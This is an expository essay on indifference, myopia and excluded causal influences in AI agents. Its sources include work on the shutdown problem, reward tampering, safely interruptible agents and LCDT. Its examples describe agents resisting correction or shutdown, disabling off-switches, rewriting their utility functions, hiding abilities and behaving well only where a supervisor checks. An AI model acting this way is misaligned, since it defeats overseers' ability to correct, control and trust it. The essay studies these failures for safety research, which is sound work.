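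The assumption that old rankings survive may fail too. Demski and Garrabrant discuss ontological crises, in which something an agent values turns out not to exist in a better model of the world. People seem to cope with some of these shifts because they value things like tables and chairs, and can keep valuing them whatever physicists discover about particles. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens to values when the everyday picture of the world changes radically.

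## What counts as indifference

An agent that knows about a variable, can change it and can foresee the results may still ignore the variable because its objective doesn't depend on it. An objective can depend on a variable directly or through other things, so indifference can be weaker, with no direct dependence, or stronger, with no dependence of either kind.

Let $x$ and $x'$ be any two values of a variable $X$, and let $w$ stand for the values of everything else. An agent is terminally indifferent to $X$ if

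$$U(x, w) = U(x', w) \quad \text{for all } x,\, x' \text{ and } w$$

A robot that scores each day only by the number of parcels it delivers is terminally indifferent to the charge in its battery. If it delivers 40 parcels on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, both days get the same score, even if it ends Monday with a full battery and Tuesday with a flat one. It will still make detours to recharge, because it delivers fewer parcels when its battery runs down.

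Full indifference rules out this instrumental concern as well. An agent is fully indifferent to $X$ if a change in $X$ makes no difference to its utility even when everything else can change in response. The chess program, for example, was fully indifferent to its spectators' enjoyment. In a causal influence diagram, terminal indifference means that no arrow runs directly from $X$ to the utility, and full indifference means that no chain of arrows connects $X$ to the utility either.

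Terminal indifference can be determined from the objective alone. Full indifference also depends on how the world works, so it can end while the objective stays the same. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives an example. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what a person wants while helping her.) Suppose designers have made a system indifferent to whether someone presses its shutdown button. The system might still find that it would benefit slightly from using the button's physical or computational resources for something else. It would then dismantle the button for parts.

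The definition also has to hold for every $w$. An agent may not care whether its shutdown button works when nobody wants to switch it off, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that this is different from a case in which people have asked it to shut down. The paper argues that agents that care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to be indifferent between obeying and defying that request. Someone who expects AI systems to care little about human preferences could reply that they would care just as little about disobeying.

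### World, experience or output

What an agent can be indifferent to depends on what its objective is about. Hubinger, commenting on a later post in Demski's sequence, distinguished objectives over states of the world, over the agent's own experience and over its output. He didn't think the list was complete. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* has a similar typology. It assumes a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment, and sorts objectives by whether they score the environment, the agent's internal state, its inputs or its outputs.

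| What the objective scores | Example | Terminally indifferent to | What the agent may want as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| States of the environment | A machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe | Its own experience | Factories, money, its own survival |
| Observations | A robot that wants a perfect virtual reality | Whatever its sensors don't pick up | Control of its sensors and their power supply |
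| Internal states | "Happiness bot", which wants only to be happy | Everything outside itself | Hardware to run on |
| Actions | "Twitch-bot", which wants only to twitch now | Everything except its present movement | Nothing |

Hubinger wanted an objective over outputs for the AI systems he had in mind, because he thought an objective over the state of the world turns into full agency too easily. For example, an agent that values its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having that experience. If an agent doesn't consider how its output will affect the world, he wrote, "then I think you might be safe".

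Another commenter added that "output" should mean the output as the agent's code defines it, like the value of a mathematical function. The output also exists physically as a pattern in memory cells, but those cells are part of the world, so an agent that valued a certain pattern in them would have a reason to guard them.

The last row of the table depends on the word "now", because if twitch-bot wanted to twitch as many times as possible over its lifetime, it would have the same reason to avoid shutdown as the yearly program in the warehouse. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes this point about an agent that maximises the total approval its actions will ever receive.

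An objective can also score the rule an agent uses to turn its internal states into actions. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* calls agents with such objectives structural. An agent that takes whichever action earns the most approval might try to persuade its overseer that it is conscious and deserves a reward. A structural agent looks for the rule that earns the most approval, and people disapprove of openly manipulative rules. It could still choose a rule that only appears safe.

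A structural agent's objective may also depend on more than it seems to. Suppose an agent is scored on how closely its rule matches an ideal one, averaged over the questions people ask. It will score better if people ask easy questions, which they will do if they believe it can't answer hard ones. The agent therefore has an incentive to hide its abilities, even though its objective was supposed to concern only its own rule.

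### Can any goal become a goal over outputs?

Demski liked Hubinger's proposal but worried that one could convert any goal over states into a goal over outputs. For each output $a$, calculate the expected utility of producing it,

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a\,]$$

and call $V$ the objective. It assigns numbers only to outputs, yet an agent that maximises it does exactly what an agent that maximises $U$ would do.

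The concerned robot subtracts 5 points for a broken shelf. Once it knows the facts, it values route A at 5 and route B at 9. A second robot stores those two numbers in a table and has no goal about shelves. Both robots take route B.

Demski assumed that Hubinger meant only sufficiently simple goals over outputs. Hubinger replied that he had almost said "simple", but that simplicity wasn't the right measure. He wanted "a function of the output that doesn't go through the consequences of said output".

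The two robots differ only in whether their scores depend on what happens to the shelf. If the staff bolt the shelf to the wall so that route A no longer breaks it, the concerned robot values A at 10 and switches to it, while the robot with the table keeps taking B. If the second robot refilled its table each morning from fresh predictions about the shelf, its scores would again depend on the consequences, even though the table still listed only routes.

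*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* uses simplicity to describe an agent from outside. In its example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. The obvious explanation is that she values the outside world. She might instead value only her observations and intensely dislike the observation of entering the simulation. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but the second needs a special exception, so the first is the more natural description. This is a sensible way to guess what Alice values, but it can't replace Hubinger's criterion, which concerns how an agent arrives at its score. Two agents could behave identically even if only one of them meets that criterion.

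### Weights on later rewards

An agent's concern for a reward can also change from one decision to the next. Demski represented this with what he called a generalised objective. Number the agent's decisions and rewards 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $f_n(i)$ be the weight that decision $n$ puts on reward $i$. Decision $n$ then aims for the highest value of

$$\sum_i f_n(i)\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the size of reward $i$. In the extreme case, which he called absolute myopia, $f_n(i)$ is 1 when $i = n$ and 0 otherwise, so each decision counts only its own reward.

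Demski suggested calling an objective myopic if its weights $f_n(i)$ cannot be written as a function of $i$ alone. Multiplying all of one decision's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the choice, so the definition has to allow such rescaling. Otherwise, ordinary exponential discounting would count as myopic.

Suppose that at step 2 an agent can take 3 points immediately or wait and get 5 points at step 3. The table shows what the agent would choose at decision 2, and what it would choose at decision 1 if it could settle the later choice in advance.

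| Objective | Decision 1's weights on rewards 1, 2, 3 | Decision 1's choice | Decision 2's weights on rewards 2, 3 | Decision 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1, 1, 1 | Wait (5 against 3) | 1, 1 | Wait (5 against 3) |
| Exponential discounting | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | Take 3 (1.5 against 1.25) | 1, 1/2 | Take 3 (3 against 2.5) |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | Wait (1.67 against 1.5) | 1, 1/2 | Take 3 (3 against 2.5) |
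| Absolute myopia | 1, 0, 0 | No preference (0 against 0) | 1, 0 | Take 3 (3 against 0) |

Under exponential discounting, decision 2's weights are double those that decision 1 put on the same rewards. Both decisions could therefore use the single list $(1/2)^i$, so the objective isn't myopic. Under hyperbolic discounting, decision 1 weights rewards 2 and 3 in the ratio 3 to 2, while decision 2 weights them 2 to 1. No single list fits both decisions, and at decision 1 the agent would want to restrict what it can choose at decision 2.

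Demski's definition of myopia covers more than indifference. The hyperbolic agent is myopic, but it gives some weight to every reward still to come in each decision. Under absolute myopia, the agent is terminally indifferent, in each decision, to every reward except that decision's own. Calling the whole agent indifferent to reward 2 would still be misleading, because it makes decision 2 solely for the sake of that reward.

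Demski noted that the weights don't capture everything he had meant by partial agency. A forecaster that cares only about the accuracy of its present forecast can still choose a self-fulfilling one, because this manipulation raises the reward that an absolutely myopic agent maximises. He also tried defining myopia as a refusal to make certain Pareto improvements (changes that benefit some decisions without harming the others). This definition covered the forecaster's case, but he found it unsatisfying because it describes only what a myopic agent fails to do.

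An agent may also not know which step it has reached. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that takes 10 points from every agent at any step after the 1,000th. A myopic agent that knew it was at step 5 would ignore this cost. But if pressing the button earned it 1 point, it wouldn't press if it thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that it was already past step 1,000. Its objective still gives no weight to later rewards, but it might be one of the agents that lose points.

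### A tie or no ranking

An agent that doesn't prefer an intact shelf to a broken one may be indifferent, meaning it values them equally, or it may not rank them at all. One can tell these cases apart by adding a small bonus to one option.

Suppose that a woman can't choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, and the travel agent then takes £10 off the mountain holiday. If she valued the two holidays equally, the discount settles it. Write $A$ for the mountains, $A^+$ for the mountains with the discount and $B$ for the sea. Then

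$$A^+ \succ A \ \text{ and } \ A \sim B \ \text{ imply } \ A^+ \succ B$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than" and $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". But she may be just as undecided as before, even though she would always take the cheaper mountain holiday over the dearer one. In that case she had no ranking of mountains against sea.

Economists have commonly held that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, disputed this and argued that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by a person's choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, show how with the example of someone who, over repeated choices, picks $x$ over $y$ half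 the time and $x$ over $z$ half the time, but always picks $y$ over $z$. If she were indifferent between $x$ and each of the others, she would also be indifferent between $y$ and $z$, and would sometimes pick $z$. It is more reasonable to think she is undecided about $x$. In the holiday example, $x$ is the sea, and $y$ and $z$ are the mountains with and without the discount.

Variation in a person's choices is limited evidence of indifference. If she picks $x$ over $y$ 99 times in 100, her choices are formally consistent with being indifferent and usually breaking the tie in favour of $x$. Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that she prefers $x$ and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood.

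Weak perception can also make a person seem to lack a ranking between options. Ok and Tserenjigmid use a model based on Luce's 1956 work, in which a person notices a difference in utility only if it exceeds a threshold. Suppose $z$, $x$ and $y$ are worth 1, 2 and 3 to her and her threshold is 1.5. She notices that $y$ is better than $z$, but she can't tell $x$ from either of them. She would choose like an undecided person, although she has a definite utility for every option. This is a form of incapacity that finer perception would remove.

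An agent whobjective gives every outcome a single number can't treat two outcomes as incomparable, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that people can distinguish options they can't compare from options they value equally, and that AI agents at the time could not.

### Ignoring a variable and leaving it alone

When an agent is indifferent between two outcomes, any bonus for one of them, however small, breaks the tie. This makes indifferent agents dangerous to the things they are indifferent to. The parcel robot, which breaks a shelf to move one extra parcel, would do the same for a hundredth of a parcel, and it would break a hundred shelves as readily as one. Nothing in its objective limits how much it changes a variable that the objective doesn't depend on.

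A program that chooses posts to maximise predicted clicks has no reason to try to change its user's opinions, but the posts that score best might still change them a lot. Designers who wanted her opinions to stay the same could lower the program's score whenever her opinions changed. The program would then care about her opinions, and depending on how the designers wrote the penalty, it might have a reason to keep her from meeting anyone who could change her mind.

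Indifference can also lead to neglect. *Human Control* (2023) examines agents whose designers compensate them for shutdown so that they don't care whether it happens. This makes them obey shutdown orders under certain conditions, one of which is that people can still shut down any subagents (further agents that the first one creates). But such agents don't prepare for a possible shutdown order, and they may create subagents that resist one, because they have no reason to spend effort on making their subagents obey.

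## Decision rules that leave out an influence the agent can model

An agent can know that its choice will change a variable, and care about the result, but still choose as if its choice had no effect on that variable, as a player in a Nash equilibrium does. An excluded channel is an influence that the agent's decision rule leaves out in this way.

Suppose two bakeries supply a town. The first bakes $x$ hundred loaves. The second sees this and bakes $y = (12 - x)/2$ hundred. A hundred loaves sell for $12 - x - y$ pounds, and baking costs nothing, so the first bakery's profit is $f = x(12 - x - y)$. Its profit changes with $x$ at the rate

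$$\frac{df}{dx} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{dx} = (12 - 2x - y) + \frac{x}{2}$$

The bracket is the direct effect of baking more, and $x/2$ is the gain from making the rival bake less. A baker who counts both terms bakes 600 loaves and earns £18. A baker who counts only the direct effect settles on 400 loaves and earns £16, even if he can predict his rival's output exactly.

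Garrabrant's stop-gradient removes the second term too, but it does so in the training process, and the trained network may not share the exclusion.

### A chess program that can rewrite its goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every situation.

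In their formal model, each action has two parts: a move in the world, and a choice of the utility function or policy that the agent will have at the next step. They compare three ways for an agent at time $t$ to value an action $a_k$ at step $k$ of its plan:

$$\text{Hedonistic:} \quad Q(a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{k+1}(h_k) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_k)\right]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:} \quad Q(a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_k) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_k)\right]$$

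$$\text{Realistic:} \quad Q(a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_k) + \gamma V^{\pi_{k+1}}(h_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history through step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after the action. $V$ is the value of everything that follows, computed by the same formula. Its superscript is the policy the agent assumes it will follow, either $\pi$, the policy it is now evaluating, or $\pi_{k+1}$, the policy the action installs.

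| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Promotes it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Avoids it | Resists correction |

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and, by the original utility function, careful play earns 0.6 a move and careless play earns 0.1. All three agents value careful play with no rewriting at $0.6/(1 - 0.9) = 6$. Now suppose the program makes a careful move and rewrites its utility function at the same time. Afterwards it plays carelessly, because its new utility function assigns 1 to every move.

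The hedonistic agent judges the future by the function it will have then, so it values this at $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. No plan can be worth more than 10, so rewriting is always optimal for this agent (Theorem 14). Everitt, Filan and colleagues add that this remains true if the agent also foresees how its behaviour will change.

The realistic agent uses its present utility function to value the careless play at $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1/(1 - 0.9) = 1.5$, so it doesn't rewrite. Theorem 16 extends this to any change of policy. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. A successor that would choose worse after some possible observation lowers the value of the action that installs it, so an optimal agent never takes that action. The agent may still make harmless changes,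 such as speeding up its code. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program to receive rewards for games it hasn't won.

The ignorant agent values rewriting at 6, the same as not rewriting, because its formula holds the current policy fixed even when an action would change it. By Theorem 15, two plans that differ only in a self-modification have the same value, provided that beliefs, utilities and policies don't depend on the record of past modifications. Whether the agent rewrites itself depends on how it breaks ties.

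Everitt, Filan and colleagues attribute the tie to the ignorant agent not realising how self-modification will affect its future actions. That would make the tie a case of incapacity. But they remark that an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still optimise the ignorant value function. Such an agent could predict every careless move it would make after the rewrite. It would still want to win at chess, and by its own utility function the rewrite would cut its prospects from 6 to 1.5. It would nevertheless value the two actions equally, because its value function doesn't use the prediction. Its objective does depend on its future policy, so it isn't indifferent in that sense either.

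### Rocks and diamonds

The realistic agent's weakness is that it would resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. For this reason, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose decision rules leave out changes to their reward function.

Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on two squares that switch the reward for each kind of object between $-1$ and $+1$.

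A standard agent maximises whatever reward it receives, so it sets both rewards to $+1$ and collects everything. The alternative is an agent that judges all future states by its current reward function. At time $k$, it replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

$S_t$ is the state of the grid at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force then, and $m$ is the last step. An agent with this objective can predict its later actions in two ways. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change them, it avoids the user and the special squares and collects rocks. If it plans as though it would pursue its current goal to the end, it has no reason to avoid the user. It sets off to collect rocks, passes the user on the way, and then collects diamonds.

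Both agents judge the future by the same utility function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say the agents differ in their "outcome principles", meaning the future actions each assumes when predicting what will happen. In the real grid, the agent's first move affects its later reward function, which affects its later moves, which affect the rocks in the goal area. The second agent plans with a diagram that omits the arrow from the later reward function to the later moves.

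The results depend on assumptions about the reward function:

| Assumption | Agent that considers changes (Claim 2) | Agent that ignores changes (Claim 3) |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't directly affect the rest of the world | Needed | Needed |
| It carries no information about how the world works | Needed | Not needed |
| It scores states of the world, not future reward functions | Needed | Needed |

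Under these assumptions, an agent that considers changes to its reward function can have only one instrumental goal for it, to preserve it, while an agent that ignores changes has no instrumental goal to influence it. The assumptions can fail in practice. An agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. One that considers changes might also provoke a correction because it would learn something useful from the user's reaction. The agent that ignores changes doesn't need the second assumption, because it plans as though it will never observe its later reward functions.

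Because the second agent ignores corrections, it also has no reason to seek them. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would keep collecting rocks instead of going there. It would also have no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked which learning algorithms leave a human supervisor's interruptions out of what they learn. They describe a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and someone then shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it may come to prefer staying inside, although its designers want it to go out.

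Two common algorithms keep a table $Q(s, a)$ of how much reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the entry towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning:} \quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:} \quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent actually takes there. If a supervisor overrides that action, Sarsa learns from the override. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, so the override never lowers its estimate.

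In one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, an agent can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step or take a route that gives 1 per step, but where a supervisor may force it to take an action that gives no reward. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and no interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and the route is worth 2. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the route, while Q-learning learns to take it whenever it is free to choose. Orseau and Armstrong also show that a small change to Sarsa, updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the override, gives it the same property as Q-learning. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which constant interruptions could prevent. They leave open whether all algorithms, in particular those that search directly for a good policy,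 could easily be changed in this way.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other changes to an agent's actions and tested four algorithms. Of these, Virtual Sarsa learns from the action its policy would have chosen, while Empirical Sarsa learns from the action that actually occurs. Evolution strategies vary the whole policy and keep changes that raise the total reward.

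In one test, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off-switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions are then random and it struggles to reach its goal. In a third, the agent does a task either in simulation or in reality, and can do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for doing the task honestly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3.

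| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour in the simulation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw in both settings, and is caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses reality, and exploits the flaw there but not in simulation |

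The simulation test produced the same policies in all 100 training runs. The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is less certain, because individual runs alternated between strategies.

Q-learning both leaves the off-switch alone and drinks the whisky because it ignores anything that will change its later actions. Designers can sometimes separate the two cases. If they recorded the action the agent chose and treated the drunken stumbling as part of the environment's response, Q-learning would learn to avoid whisky. In the simulation test, evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite earning less, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

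The ignorant chess program is a clearer example than Q-learning of a decision rule that leaves out an influence the agent can model, because the program has a complete world model. A Q-learning agent's table contains no prediction of when a supervisor will interrupt, so the agent lacks both a model of the interruptions and a rule that would use one.

### Other people's choices

Causal decision theory leaves out connections that aren't causal. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* opens with an election in which Kang has 50,220 votes and Kodos has 50,833. One more vote for Kang would not change the result. But 700 of Kang's supporters are still at home, and all of them will use the same reasoning to decide whether to vote. If they all vote, Kang wins with 50,920. One of them could know this and badly want Kang to win, but under causal decision theory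 she would still count only her own vote, because her choice doesn't cause the others to vote.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a mistake. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent has no influence over the others, so there is nothing to leave out. The approach looks more sensible in a standard problem where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Refusing a cigarette would be evidence of not having the lesion, but it wouldn't prevent cancer.

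Hubinger helped develop a rule that leaves out causal influences too. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* calls it "lonely" causal decision theory. An LCDT agent uses a causal diagram that marks every agent's decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to a later decision of its own. It then predicts those decisions using the same guess about what it will do, whichever option it is considering.

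LCDT is meant to prevent deception. The policy that behaved well only in simulation earned more because its good behaviour changed what the supervisor did. An LCDT agent that regarded the supervisor as an agent would expect no such benefit. Hubinger claimed only that an agent which misbehaves after release would also misbehave in training, where its designers could see and correct it, not that the rule would make an agent behave well.

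The rule greatly limits what an agent will do. An LCDT agent sees no reason to ask someone to open a door, or to give a correct answer to a person who will grade it. Its developers therefore suggested using it mainly to imitate people, which it can do without influencing anyone by comparing its output with a prediction of what a person would do. The rule also depends on marking the agents correctly. If the diagram represented a person as a collection of nerve cells and marked none of them as agents, the rule would cut no links and the agent could deceive that person.

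Commenters pointed out that the rule can also make the agent's predictions contradict each other. Suppose the agent can burn a kite that a man is about to fly. The rule doesn't let burning the kite change his decision, so the agent predicts both that the kite will be gone and that he will probably be flying it. Hubinger accepted this, arguing that the contradiction arises only while the agent is choosing and doesn't affect what it learns. Commenters also objected that an agent could change the results of a person's decision without changing the decision itself, for instance by swapping the wires behind two buttons before she presses one. Hubinger's collaborator replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so an overseer could notice it.

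The most serious objection concerned imitation, the use for which the rule was meant. To simulate a person, the agent may have to build something that counts as another agent. The original agent would then ignore some effects of its own adjustments to the simulation, and adjust it badly. Hubinger called this a real concern and hoped that the agent could simulate people without creating agents inside itself, but conceded that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

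### Closer to incapacity or to indifference

LCDT's defenders described its exclusion of the agent's influence on others in two ways. Hubinger's description sounds like indifference, since he said that the agent should know about this influence and that "it just shouldn't care about that". His collaborator said that the agent learns about the influence but will "forget its own ability to do that when deciding", which sounds like incapacity.

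There is a good case for calling the ignorant chess program indifferent. Incapacity usually ends when an agent learns more, but this program can learn everything about self-modification and still rank its actions the same way. One could also say that its real objective is the ignorant value function, since that is what it maximises, and that by this measure it loses nothing when it rewrites itself.

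But this uses the word "objective" too broadly. An objective ranks outcomes, and the ignorant and realistic programs rank finished games in the same way, so they have the same objective. They differ only in how they predict which game will follow from an action. The baker who earns £16 would also rather have £18. Langlois and Everitt write of designers who "intentionally blind agents" to parts of their environment, and blindness is a kind of incapacity.

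The cases come apart when one changes the agent's world model and its decision rule separately. Suppose that a channel would help an agent if its objective depended on the result, and that only one thing has kept the agent from using it:

| Why the agent ignores the channel | Give it an accurate world model | Give it a rule that counts every influence |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't represent the influence | Starts to use it | No change |
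| Its objective doesn't depend on the result | No change | No change |
| Its decision rule leaves the influence out | No change | Starts to use it |

An excluded channel is therefore closer to incapacity than to indifference, because the agent still cares about the result and would try to influence it under another decision rule. Learning alone doesn't remove the exclusion, but changing the rule can, and the agent may have no reason to keep the rule. The ignorant chess program, for example, would be as willing to install a realistic policy as to leave itself unchanged.

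## Telling the two apart by behaviour

Staff who watched a robot take route A and break a shelf every morning couldn't tell whether it was the indifferent robot or the concerned one that hadn't yet learnt the truth. To find out, they would have to change something and see whether the robot's choice changed too.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which is its objective, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the result,

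$$\pi = p(R)$$

and tries to work back to $R$. Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial: let the planner produce that policy whatever reward function it receives. For a robot that takes route A, the candidates include these:

| Reward function | Planner | Why the robot takes route A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per parcel | Picks the best route | 10 is more than 9 |
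| 1 point per parcel, minus 5 for a broken shelf | Picks the best route, but thinks both are equally risky for the shelf | 7.5 is more than 6.5 |
| Zero for everything | Always takes route A | It would do so for any reward |
| 1 point for taking route A | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 is more than 0 |
| Minus 1 point per parcel | Picks the worst route | −10 is less than −9 |

The top two rows are indifference and incapacity. The other three look absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not exclude them if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Any pair that fits will generate the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward for following that policy. The pairs built this way are therefore about as short as any pair that fits. The pair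 in which the agent hates parcels and picks the worst route needs only two more minus signs than the pair in which it likes them.

They also argue, without proof, that a sensible account of a human would be much longer, because it would have to give the exact size of every bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

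More observation doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that haven't come up. An experiment can separate the candidates only if we assume something about how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's motives. The tests below assume that an agent will use a new ability to serve the objective it already had.

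Experiments can identify an agent's goal under strong enough assumptions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list these assumptions: the agent maximises utility perfectly and behaves just as well in new environments, everything relevant is observable, and the experimenter can design the environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

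### Restoring the missing ability

An experimenter can give an agent whatever it might lack, one thing at a time. She could tell the robot which route breaks the shelf, hand the driver a remote control for the traffic lights, or give the chess beginner an hour to think about a pawn move. If the agent then chooses differently, it already cared about that part of the world but lacked the ability to act on that concern.

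She can also make the variable matter more. Suppose she offers both robots a bonus of 5 points whenever the shelf is intact, and the indifferent robot knows that route A breaks it. That robot now values A at 10 and B at $9 + 5 = 14$, so it switches to B. The concerned robot still thinks the shelf is equally likely to break on either route, so it adds 2.5 to both values, gets 10 for A and 9 for B, and stays on A. A third robot knows the facts and cares about the shelf, but its decision rule treats the shelf's condition as fixed when it compares routes, so it stays on A with or without the bonus.

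The table assumes that the indifferent agent and the agent with an excluded channel lack no relevant ability.

| What the experimenter does | Incapable agent with latent concern | Indifferent agent | Agent with an excluded channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how its actions affect the variable | Changes its choice if it lacked this information | No change | No change |
| Gives it a means of affecting the variable | Changes its choice if it lacked a means | No change | No change |
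| Gives it more time to plan | Changes its choice if it lacked time | No change | No change |
| Attaches a large bonus to the variable | No change until it has the ability | Changes its choice | No change |
| Asks it to predict what its action will do | May get it wrong | Gets it right | Gets it right |

Supplying one thing at a time shows which ability an agent lacks only if it lacks just one. A driver who finds a remote control on her seat but doesn't know what it operates will ignore it, just as she ignored the lights. The experimenter therefore has to try combinations as well.

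An agent may also stay put because it cares only a little. The robot that subtracts half a point for a broken shelf takes route A even when it knows everything. If the experimenter raised the load on route B from 9 parcels to 9.8, this robot would switch, since A is worth only 9.5 to it, while an indifferent robot would stay on A. (This is a cousin of the small bonus that separates a tie from a missing ranking.)

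The agent may also not have understood what it was told. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because the wording confused her, and a language model may fail it because it can't answer in the required format, even though it assigns the highest probability to the right completion. If a robot switches to route B once the bonus is on offer, it must have understood the explanation about the shelf, so misunderstanding can't be why it ignored the shelf before.

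### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a general version of this test. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

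$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this will set off to the left in order to end up on the right. Its policy depends on how its choice affects its position, which is evidence that it is trying to influence its position.

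To test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, for example by giving out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. If it keeps adapting, it must like being on the right.

The adaptation test can show that the mouse is indifferent to a change only if the experimenter has first made sure that the mouse knows about it. A change that happens once and without warning can't affect the mouse's choice, whatever it wants. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing the mouse on the ice repeatedly, so that it can learn.

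The same requirement causes trouble with trained AI systems, as it does with thermostats. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat and its designers together are, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They take the same view of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The policy is frozen once training stops, so it won't adapt, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different one. An experimenter who finds that a frozen policy ignores a change should therefore retrain it in the changed environment before calling it indifferent.

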